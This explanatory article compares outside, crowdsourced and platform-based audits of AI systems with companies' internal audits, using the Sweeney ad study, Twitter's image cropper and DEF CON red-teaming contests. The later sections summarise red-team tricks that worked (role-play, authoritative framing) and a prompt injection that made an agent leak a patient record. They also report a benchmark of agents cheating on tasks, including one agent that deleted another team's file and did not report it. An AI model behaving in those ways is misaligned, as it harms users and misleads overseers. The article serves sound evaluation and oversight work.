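# Open and crowdsourced audits of AI systems in use, compared with companies' own audits

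## What it means to audit an algorithm in use

An algorithm audit is a planned test of how an automated system behaves. The auditor usually gives the system chosen inputs and examines its outputs. Audited systems include those that rank search results, pick advertisements, screen job applicants, set prices and answer questions in conversation. The companies and agencies that control these systems (their owners) run audits, as do academics, journalists, regulators and volunteers with no tie to the owner. Some of these outside auditors work through open platforms, which are public services where outsiders can set, run or judge tests.

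Latanya Sweeney ran an early outside audit of ads supplied by Google, reported in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). A Google search for her own name had brought up the ad "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", placed by Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records and that held no arrest record under that name. To find out whether such ads followed a racial pattern, she collected 2,184 full names of real people, with first names that American parents had given mostly to black babies (DeShawn, Latoya) or mostly to white babies (Geoffrey, Jill). In the autumn of 2012 she searched each name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google. On Reuters, 291 of the 488 Instant Checkmate ads for black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", or 60%, compared with 308 of 638, or 48%, for white-identifying names. If race made no difference, chance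 would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. On Google's own site, where Sweeney also counted ads with the word "criminal", the shares were 92% and 80%.

Sweeney's study has the parts that any such test needs. The input is what the auditor gives the system, here a name typed into a search box. The output is what the system returns, here the ads on the results page. The comparison is the difference the auditor builds into the inputs, here between black-identifying and white-identifying names. The measure is what the auditor counts in the outputs, here the share of Instant Checkmate ads that suggest an arrest. Together these parts make up a task, the unit of a test. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (Epstein, Payne and colleagues, 2018) divides the study in much the same way, into a stimulus, treatment groups, an AI system and a measured behaviour.

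The same data can give very different results depending on what an audit measures. On google.com, Sweeney recorded 366 Instant Checkmate ads for 835 black-identifying names and only 66 for 1,349 white-identifying names. If she had compared how often the company's ads appeared, the gap on that site would have been about 44 ads per hundred names against 5, far wider than the gap in the ads' wording.

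*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes an audit as submitting many inputs x to a system A and recording each output A(x). Sometimes the auditor has a precise rule to check. For example, if a company says its flight-search site lists flights from lowest to highest price, a single flight listed above a cheaper one refutes the claim. Real systems accept far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who makes N queries without finding a violation has only statistical evidence that violations are rare, on the order of less than one in N. When there is no rule to check, the auditor collects many inputs and outputs to work out what drives the results.

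Answering Sweeney's question required rates rather than a single ad, because there were exceptions in both directions. For example, 81% of the Instant Checkmate ads on Reuters for Dustin, a name that parents gave mostly to white babies, had "arrest" wording.

### Where the word comes from

The term "audit", as applied to algorithms, comes from studies of discrimination as well as from accountancy. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace this use to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. Sweeney took part of her list of names from one of these studies.

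Some papers also use "audit" in the accountant's stricter sense. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an AI audit as a systematic evaluation against criteria set in advance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines an audit as a check of performance against expected behaviour, and adds that by convention the work of journalists, academics and non-profit groups does not count as auditing, however much it has exposed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term in its title for outside verification of leading AI developers that draws on deep access to non-public information. Sweeney's study would not qualify, since she saw only what any visitor to the two sites could see.

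Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) point out in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that aerospace certification requires independent auditors, a traceable procedure that follows a standard, and tests of the whole system wherever the whole system can fail. Much of the work called AI auditing lacks even an independent auditor. Defining an audit broadly, as a planned test by anyone, is better for comparing outsiders with companies because stricter definitions limit in advance who can take part.

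### Why a system in use is hard to test

A deployed system is one that people already use or are affected by. An outsider auditing such a system cannot freeze it, repeat a test exactly or look at the code when a result is odd, all of which a researcher can do with a model on a laboratory machine.

An algorithm in use changes as its owners adjust the model and the software around it, and as users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An owner may also change the system because of the audit. Sweeney anticipated this. Before announcing anything, she captured another round of results for the names in her study across 30 websites, because online advertising is easy to alter.

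An algorithm in use also adapts to the user. Two people may get different pages for the same request, and so may one person who makes it twice. Sweeney cleared the browser's stored history before each search to limit this, and spread the searches over different days, machines and parts of the United States. Results still varied: her list accidentally included 62 names twice, and 37 of them drew different ads on Reuters the second time. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) identifies the changing, short-lived nature of algorithmically selected content as a main obstacle to studying it.

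Personalisation also hides patterns from the people it affects. In 2022 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, gave the example of a woman rejected by a résumé-screening program that let through a man with similar experience. She has no way of knowing this unless someone compares the two cases.

Owners treat their code and data as trade secrets, so an outsider usually has to infer how a system works from its behaviour. That behaviour may not come from the model alone, because a deployed system also includes other software, data and the setting in which people use it. Davis and colleagues argue that testing the model by itself misses failures that arise when these parts interact.

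### Five designs for an audit

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways a researcher might audit an internet platform. Later writers still use the list, with small changes.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains the program and reads it | The rules as the engineers wrote them | How those rules behave once real data runs through them |
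| User survey | Asks users what they saw, or collects records from them | What real people encountered, without disturbing the system | Why they encountered it, since nobody controlled the conditions |
| Scraping | Sends many automated requests and saves the replies | What the system gives out publicly, in bulk | How it treats people as individual users, or what causes a pattern |
| Test accounts | Has programs pose as users who differ in one chosen respect | Whether that one difference changes the output | What happens to real people with real histories |
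| Crowdsourced audit | Has many paid or volunteer participants carry out set tasks | How the system responds to human users under planned conditions | How it treats kinds of people whom the participants neither belong to nor imitate |

US regulators tried something close to a code audit in 1984. After American Airlines had biased its booking system towards its own flights, they required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that disclosure would work for a modern platform. The harm may come from the code combined with a particular body of data, rather than from an explicit instruction to discriminate, and reading the code alone will not reveal it. The researchers cite the discussion site Reddit, which published most of its ranking code. Expert programmers then disagreed in public about what part of it did. Publishing all the code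 would also help spammers.

A user survey depends on people remembering accurately and answering candidly, and its sample must include enough of the people whom the system might treat badly. Collecting data automatically, through saved pages or a browser add-on, relies less on memory but does not improve the sample.

Test accounts (called sock puppets in the literature) most closely resemble the old housing studies, with programs in place of hired actors. They give the auditor the most control, but they put false data into a live system, and in 2014 Sandvig and colleagues thought that both scraping and test accounts risked breaking the US law against computer intrusion. A crowdsourced audit differs from test accounts only in using human testers, which they thought would probably be enough to make it legal. They found this distinction absurd, but it was part of their reason for calling crowdsourcing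 the most promising of the five designs. They saw cost as its main drawback.

Actual audits mix these designs. Sweeney typed well over half of her searches by hand and automated the rest, which resembles scraping. She also deliberately varied the names, as a housing auditor varies the applicants.

### Who the auditor answers to

In principle, a company's own staff or outsiders could use any of these designs. The kinds of auditor differ in who pays for the audit, who chooses the questions and who decides what to publish.

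In an internal audit, the owner's employees do the testing and the owner decides all three matters. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), internal auditors mainly aim to improve a product before release, check that it complies with regulations and prevent damage to the company's reputation. In a contracted audit, the owner chooses and pays an outside firm. The contract sets what the firm will examine and often what it may say afterwards. This arrangement leaves obvious room for conflicts of interest. In an independent audit, the owner neither employs nor pays the auditor, who chooses the question and publishes the answer. Regulators, academics, reporters and volunteers do audits of this kind.

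It helps to define these labels because researchers use "third-party" in conflicting ways. Cen and Alur call a hired firm an "external" auditor and keep "third-party" for auditors the owner has not hired. Raji and colleagues describe an older convention in which "third-party" can include auditors the owner has hired. Their example is the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which was a contracted audit because Facebook itself engaged a non-profit organisation to do it.

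Some cases are still hard to classify. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still depend on its goodwill for early access to a model, and the developer can then influence the timing and scope of the work. Sweeney chose her own question and published despite legal threats, both strong signs of independence, but her paper acknowledges a gift from Google among its sources of support.

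### What the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Cen and Alur observe that anyone who has used Google Search or ChatGPT has had this kind of access. White-box access also lets an auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training, which determine its answers) and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly and see what changes.

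*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds two further terms. Grey-box access is partial, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigned to the words it might have produced. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the owner's internal test results. The levels are separate, so an auditor could have all of a model's weights without knowing anything about its training data. How much each level adds to an audit is disputed.

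Sweeney had black-box access, which let her see the ads but not why they were shown. Advertisers could give Google several versions of an ad, and Google's software then showed most often whichever version had drawn the most clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied the "arrest" versions more often for black-identifying names, which its founders denied. Or it might have supplied the same versions for all names, and the public might have clicked on "arrest" versions more often beside black-identifying names, which would have led the software to show them there more often. Either explanation fits the ads that Sweeney saw, and she left the cause open. To tell them apart, she would have needed the advertiser's submissions and Google's click records, which are outside-the-box information.

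The two companies held those records, so their staff could have looked for the cause in ways that outside searches, however many, would not allow. The public would then have had to take their word for the answer. Sweeney could not explain the pattern, but she could show that it existed, and anyone with a browser could have tried the same searches. What can open testing and the owner's testing each establish about a system that the other cannot?

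## How companies audit their own systems

When a company's own staff audit a system, they can ask for records that Sweeney never saw. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a procedure for conducting such internal audits before a product launches. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. The paper illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy that has two clients and five principles (transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy). One client wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

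### The five stages of an internal audit

The first stage is scoping, when the product may not have been built yet. The product team gives the auditors a description of what it plans to build and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes whom the product might harm and how badly. An internal ethics board reviews the proposal and records its views. At worst, the photo booth would annoy or exclude a customer, while an error by the child abuse tool could leave a child in danger or break up a family.

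In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built which part of the system, read the records of earlier versions and interview the engineers, because decisions that look sensible individually can cause problems together. They still run no tests, but they begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For the smile detector, the list includes failing to work for autistic people and for people from cultures where one is expected not to smile in formal photographs.

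Next the auditors collect documents, using a checklist of what the product team should have written during development. The checklist includes a model card, which describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes a dataset in a similar way. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the team write it, or they can write it themselves. The datasheet in the example shows that about 78% of the faces in the smile detector's dataset belong to people aged 45 or under.

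In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they ranked as most serious. They then rate each risk high, medium or low, according to how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They find that the smile detector works less well for some groups, which conflicts with the fairness principle.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and draw up a repair plan with the engineers. For the photo booth, they might plan to retrain the model on more varied faces and ask customers for permission on the screen, after which the company could go ahead. The company might delay or drop the child abuse tool. The auditors put all the paperwork into a "design history file", an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, and summarise it in a final report.

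Raji and colleagues specify who writes many of these documents, but not who must sign off each stage. The ethics board gives its views on the intended use, and the audit team and the company's leaders can review the repair plan before they decide about release. The researchers also leave open how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be before auditors should accept it. Because both clients are imaginary, the paper shows how such an audit would run but gives no evidence of how many faults it would catch. The researchers point to finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals, where internal audits have helped to control risk, but add that internal audits there are only one part of a wider system of checks.

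### A system card from 2026

Developers of leading AI models publish much of their own testing in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities and safety. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review. The two names refer to one underlying model, but only Fable has extra classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests.

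In the card, Anthropic reports cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.1 on tests including ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, and says that it did substantially better than Claude Opus 5, another of the company's models, on almost all of them. Anthropic's staff could measure the model without Fable's classifiers interfering. But when outsiders tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, classifiers blocked some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model, which answered in Fable's place, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes. Some of these testers also withheld their private prompts because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

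Readers of the card still have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic summarises results from its "internal evaluation suite", which outsiders could check only with a copy of the suite. It also reports increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, and refers readers to an August 2026 risk report for the discussion. The public version of that report has redactions.

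Some of the most useful test material comes from a company's own operations. OpenAI ran a simulation of its model GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (acting against what its developers or users intended) as Sol, another OpenAI model. These tasks probably resemble real work more closely than most invented tests, but nobody without access to the task records could repeat the simulation.

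A system card can also include work by outsiders. Anthropic replaced the 5.1 models in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card for the new models covers biological threats, cybersecurity and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. It also has a section on a report by METR, an outside evaluator, on the model's capabilities (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

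### What staff can do and what they miss

The case for internal audits is strong, partly because staff can examine a model's training data, its earlier versions and records of how colleagues built it. Staff can also test the system before launch, whereas outsiders usually arrive afterwards, when it may already have hurt someone. When staff find a fault, they can trace it to the data or the design and work with the engineers to fix it. Raji and colleagues add that staff can recommend changes to how the whole company develops products, and that their paperwork could help outside auditors later.

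That last benefit depends on the company releasing the paperwork, which rarely happens. *Can AI be Auditable?* gives this as one reason outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. Another is that companies carry them out in different ways.

Another problem is that auditors following the 2020 procedure measure a product against principles the company itself has declared, so they may never look for a harm that those principles leave out. The researchers accept that internal auditors share an interest with the people whose work they check, and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. But even honest staff will miss harms that nobody on the team has the experience to recognise.

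### Bringing users into the audit

Some companies try to fill these gaps by asking users to help. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had tried this. All of them had also used internal testing or fairness toolkits (software that computes differences between groups) and found these methods too narrow. One interviewee worked on a language product although nobody on the development team spoke the language. Another team wrote fictional profiles of Black musicians to try to imagine their views, then realised that the profiles reflected what a group of white people already believed.

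Users found problems that the staff had missed. One company paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to flag offensive sentences, and the workers found many that its model had labeled harmless.

Recruiting the right people was difficult. Half of the interviewees relied heavily on personal networks or on users they already knew, so they lacked contacts in the communities they knew least. For example, an American company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between them, whose name the two countries dispute, were offensive. Another team tried to list the groups it should recruit from but was overwhelmed by the number of possible combinations.

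The interviewees also disagreed about how much guidance to give. Users with too little guidance misunderstood the task or left out details the engineers needed. But six of the 12 feared that too much guidance would teach users to think like the company's own staff, which would defeat the purpose of asking them. If staff ask users whether an answer is biased against women, for instance, users may look for that and miss a problem the staff haven't thought of.

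The reports that came back were hard to interpret. In most crowdsourced work, a company can discard the answers of someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone else. But in an audit, that person may be the only one who recognises an insult, and a majority vote would then hide the problem the company had recruited users to find. Yet all 12 interviewees said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. A product manager told one of them that a complicated account of users' experiences, without a percentage, was "distracting and counterproductive".

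Other obstacles came from higher in the organization. Six interviewees worried about bad publicity, and one described users who looked for the worst possible output and posted it on social media instead of reporting it to the company. Eight said companies would prioritize some users' complaints over others', such as a well-known research institute's over a community college student's. Privacy rules made it hard to collect the user details that would show whose views a report represented. One interviewee said data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve a study with a neglected community, but no such evidence existed because nobody had studied that community.

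Twelve people are too few to show how common these practices are. All were in the United States, most worked for large companies, and Deng and colleagues describe them as passionate about fixing harmful behaviour in their systems. Companies with less committed staff probably do less of this work.

### Twitter's image cropper

Twitter's staff, its users and outside researchers all tested the company's image cropper, which makes it useful for comparing audits. Twitter began using the cropper in 2018 to trim photos for display in people's feeds. A model trained on recordings of people's eye movements gave each part of a photo a "saliency" score, which predicted how likely people were to look there first. The software then cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

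Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how staff tested the company's image-cropping model for bias before release. They joined two faces from different groups into one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the point the model scored highest. They did this 200 times for each of four pairings: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. They found no bias. Twitter did not publish the test, and later called this an oversight.

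In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users spent the weekend testing their own photos, as Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) recounts. One image contained both Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then US Senate majority leader, and the preview showed McConnell. Twitter replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias but that it had more analysis to do, Texas Public Radio (2020) reported. Users also complained that the software sometimes cropped photos of women to show their bodies instead of their faces.

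One user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs on a plain white background, to measure how often the cropper favoured one race over another instead of relying on a few striking photos. In those trials, the cropper favoured Black faces.

Twitter's staff then repeated their analysis on a much larger scale. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings of these groups they joined 10,000 random pairs of photos, which gave a margin of error of about one percentage point. With no bias, each group would win 50% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarises the results:

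| Comparison | Favoured group | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 |

These numbers help explain why the first test found nothing. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven points. If the photos in that test were similar, it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a four-point racial gap and roughly a three in five chance of detecting the gap between women and men, which it also missed. The staff asked a sensible question before launch but ran too few trials to answer it. If they had published the test, a statistician could have pointed this out two years earlier.

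The researchers also scored each photo separately and compared the scores, which users looking at finished crops could not do. The preference for white men became a preference for Black men, the preference for white women shrank, and the preference for women over men remained. So the racial gap depended partly on how the photos looked side by side. This may be because most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more. That explanation would also fit the user's opposite result on a white background, but Yee and colleagues call it speculative.

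To investigate the complaint that the software focused on women's bodies, the researchers examined 100 photos of each sex. In at most three of each hundred, the software cropped away from the head, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt. The researchers concluded that the model probably had no built-in tendency to focus on women's bodies, but that cropping a photo to a woman's chest could still demean her, whatever the software had picked out. Cropping men and women this way equally often would not solve the problem, and the researchers recommended that Twitter stop using saliency to crop photos.

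Twitter largely agreed, and in May 2021 it began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped to all users of its mobile apps. It said that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". Twitter still used the cropper elsewhere, including on its website, while it worked on replacing it.

That summer Twitter also held a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for showing that a system treats people unfairly. Twitter (2021) shared the model and the cropping code and gave anyone a week to find harms that its staff had missed. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). About 30 entries arrived, most in the last few hours, and the staff had less than two days to read and grade them. Four judges, including Twitter's head of security, then chose the winners.

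Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize. He compared the model's scores for faces before and after altering them, and found that it preferred younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the other winners. The second-placed entry showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and also examined how it treated people with disabilities. The third showed that the model preferred English to Arabic script in memes. Another winner found that it favoured emojis with lighter skin, and the last showed that adding a simple border to an image could prevent the cropping.

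Twitter's analysis had covered gender and race, with race divided into two categories. In one week, outsiders added age, body shape, disability and language, using a model that Twitter's staff had been able to examine for years. The outsiders needed the company's code for some of this work, but they differed from the staff mainly in what they thought to ask.

Twitter still set the scoring rules, which gave more points to harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the scoring but told Tech Brew that this weighting would discourage research on small groups, such as trans people, who can suffer some of the worst harms. Staff felt strongly about some low-scoring entries, so they created a category of honourable mentions for them. Twitter nevertheless planned to use the rules in its internal risk assessments, where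 the same weighting could discourage its own auditors from studying harms to small groups.

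## Who runs the tests on open platforms

Twitter wrote the rules for its 2021 contest, which lasted a week and covered one model. In 2018, researchers at the MIT Media Lab had proposed TuringBox, a permanent public site where outsiders could test all kinds of algorithms and write the tests themselves.

### TuringBox

Epstein and colleagues wanted to correct an imbalance in AI research. They searched the abstracts of 7,241 papers from NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for phrases such as "we propose" and "we examine", and found that papers introducing new models were multiplying faster than papers studying existing ones. The count is crude, since it would treat a paper proposing a new way to test old models as one introducing a new model. But their explanation is plausible: AI researchers build careers on new systems, and the social scientists who know how to run experiments on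 behaviour often can't install a model or write a program to query one.

TuringBox would bring the two groups together. "Contributors" would upload algorithms, or programs that query systems already in use, and "examiners" would post tasks for them. In *TuringBox*, Epstein, Payne and colleagues explain that the contributor would upload a file of Python or JavaScript code, and the site would feed it a dummy input to check that it works. The examiner would pick some algorithms, supply a dataset and get the outputs back without writing any code. One demonstration let users check whether commercial image-recognition services treat people differently by body type, a factor Twitter's staff later left out of their analysis of the image cropper. In another, users swapped words such as "white" and "black" throughout a large body of text and saw how much a program's estimate of the text's mood changed.

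The researchers listed five properties that such a site needs:

- Examiners can define their own measures and choose their own inputs, because a fairness researcher and an engineer may want different numbers from the same model.
- Everyone tests the same running copy of an algorithm, with its settings stated, instead of rebuilding it from a published description.
- Tests from different research communities run in one shared computing environment.
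- The site can take in new kinds of AI problem as they appear.
- The site covers three ranges of access. Some algorithms come as code that the site can run itself. Others answer only through a remote programming interface, or API. Others have no such interface, so someone has to observe them "in the field" with a purpose-built script, as researchers had done with prices on shopping sites.

None of the seven existing platforms in the comparison covered all three ranges. The requirements also conflict. TuringBox could store a script that queries a shopping site, but the site can change its prices or software, so two examiners who run the script a week apart might be testing different systems.

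TuringBox would have rewarded participants with reputation points rather than money. Contributors would have earned points when their algorithms did well on accuracy, fairness or other measures that examiners chose. Examiners would have earned points for the quality of their studies, as judged by other examiners and by contributors. Contributors whose algorithms did badly would therefore have had a say in the reputation of the examiners who tested them.

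There seems to be no public record that the full TuringBox site ever opened. A copy of the website on Ziv Epstein's pages still carries the notice that it is "not yet a functional site" and that the full version is coming soon. MIT Media Lab lists it under *Archived projects*. The assumption that reputation would attract both sides was therefore never really tested.

### Later hosts

Other organisations have since built platforms with some of the features promised for TuringBox. These platforms differ in who may set a test, who runs it and who pays for it.

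| Host | Who sets the test | Who runs it | Who pays | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuringBox | Any examiner | The site's servers | No payments between users; both sides earn reputation | No record of a launch |
| Codabench | Any organiser | The organiser's computers, or a small free service | Mostly the organiser | Active and growing |
| Hugging Face Community Evals | Whoever maintains a benchmark dataset | Usually whoever submits the score | Usually whoever runs the test | Active |
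| Weval | Anyone, though public listing starts with a proposal | The host | Free to users | Its host lists it as a current project |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan's researchers | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, which also works for companies it tests | Launched in December 2026 |

Codabench comes closest to the original design. Staff at LISN, a computer science laboratory at Université Paris-Saclay, administer it, and anyone can set up a contest on it. In most contests the organiser supplies data and participants submit algorithms, but Codabench also supports an "inverted benchmark", in which the organiser supplies the algorithms and participants submit data meant to challenge them, which makes the participants examiners in TuringBox's sense. The site lists 1,368 public competitions and almost 71,000 users, and it fully replaced its predecessor, CodaLab, when CodaLab closed at the end of 2025.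 Organisers who want to run participants' code have to provide their own computers, because the free service is meant for small jobs and stops jobs after 20 minutes.

People mostly use Codabench to build better algorithms. Its most popular contest of 2025, with 1,220 participants, was about decoding electrical recordings of the brain, according to the site's newsletter. Most of the other contests in the newsletter also ask for new methods, for tasks such as identifying tree species from the air or predicting failures in data centres. Codabench already has the tools to study existing systems, but its contests show the same imbalance that Epstein and colleagues complained about.

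Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, has handed much of the testing to its users. According to its *Leaderboards and Evaluations*, the company used to curate the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of language models. *Hugging Face introduces leaderboards to evaluate model performance and trustworthiness* describes some other early leaderboards where users could submit open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the company generally chose which closed models to include.

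Under the newer system, a benchmark's dataset page can host a ranking, and each model's page stores the scores that feed into it. Anyone can propose a score, and a "verified" badge marks results that others can reproduce, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026). The company introduced the system because papers, model cards and testing sites gave different scores for the same model. InfoQ (2026) found that early reactions were few but largely positive. Still, if a score has no badge, readers have to trust whoever submitted it, who may be the model's own developer.

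Weval is for people who know a subject but don't work in AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, which hosts it, describes it as free and open. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* suggests that a neurosurgeon or a teacher could use it to set the criteria for a good answer in their own field. The site re-runs tests automatically so that readers can follow models over time. Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* explains that people who write tests can keep their results private or propose them for the public site. Someone can therefore write a test for a small clinic even if it interests nobody else.

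Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, keeps much more control. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's own researchers write the tests, run them on each new model and publish the results. They keep the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. One of the 17 tests measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat to complete ordinary work. Each agent faces 25 scenarios, and the testers repeat each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

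Gray Swan calls its evaluations independent, but it also helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test models before release (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Simple favouritism towards clients can't explain the cheating results, since Google's model did so badly. But these client relationships could still influence which tests Gray Swan writes, and outsiders can't check the questions.

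### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

Besides writing test questions, the public can red-team AI models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. In August 2023, 2,244 people took part in a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI built the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

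According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks. They tested eight models without knowing which company had made each one. Kasten adds in *AI needs wizards* that some of the models had features deliberately weakened for teaching.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list tasks such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, invent a US law, or excuse human rights violations. When contestants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. To simplify grading, the rules required false claims about politics or economics to be checkable on Wikipedia, and contradictions to be obvious to an independent third party.

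Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%, although the slides give 45.39% without explaining the difference. Submissions succeeded most often on plain facts. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation. The top three contestants each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

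In 2024 the organisers released a dataset of the conversations and a report by Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) quotes at length. The most successful tricks resembled ordinary use, such as asking a model to play a role or write a story, or speaking with authority about a subject. Users who confidently state a false belief might therefore get a false answer without meaning to trick the model. A company's security staff could easily miss this if they tested only deliberate attacks.

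The dataset does not identify which company's model produced each output, so the public could not learn whose product had failed. A direct comparison would have been unfair anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra safety layers. People from Google and Cohere co-wrote the report, and the companies received it for review before publication. The authors maintain that they did their analysis independently.

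Sven Cattell of AI Village, one of the organisers, was the harshest critic. In an essay published under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" in DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack*, he argued that public red teaming of a model "is not possible" because nobody has properly documented what these models are supposed to do. He wanted AI companies to adopt something like the software industry's disclosure programmes, in which outsiders can report flaws at any time and the company has to respond.

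Cattell is right that testers need to know what counts as a failure, but many failures are clear without documentation. A chatbot that reveals a credit card number or makes up a law has failed, regardless of what is in its model card. His objection is stronger where people disagree about the right answer, such as how much help with hacking a programming assistant should give.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

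AI Village redesigned the contest for 2024 along the lines Cattell wanted. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), participants examined a single model and practised reporting its flaws, using test software from the UK's AI Security Institute. A winner explained in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that a flaw counted only if the model card did not cover it. Nearly 500 people took part. The model's makers gave them feedback on their reports, which would have been difficult under the anonymous format of 2023.

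In 2025 Gray Swan and the same institute ran a much longer event to test AI agents. From 8 March to 6 April, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, whose names the organisers hid during the contest. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) reported that contestants were trying to produce 44 specific harmful behaviours. In one attack, hidden instructions led an agent to reveal another patient's medical record. According to The Decoder, every system failed at least some of the time.

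The extra time let contestants test the models much more. At DEF CON in 2023, participants and models exchanged about 164,000 messages, or roughly 73 per contestant. The 2025 contestants averaged some 900 attempts each. A single contestant with a month would probably find a fault that appears once in several hundred attempts, while one with 50 minutes would probably miss it.

### What bounties reward

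Bounties pay testers for what they find, regardless of how long they spend. At DEF CON in 2024, AI Village paid $7,850 in bounties to 48 people, an average of about $164. Nine in ten participants got nothing. The 2025 contest had $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 for each successful attack. This is very cheap labour for the organisers. Bounties can also attract unexpected talent. The top earner in 2024 had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

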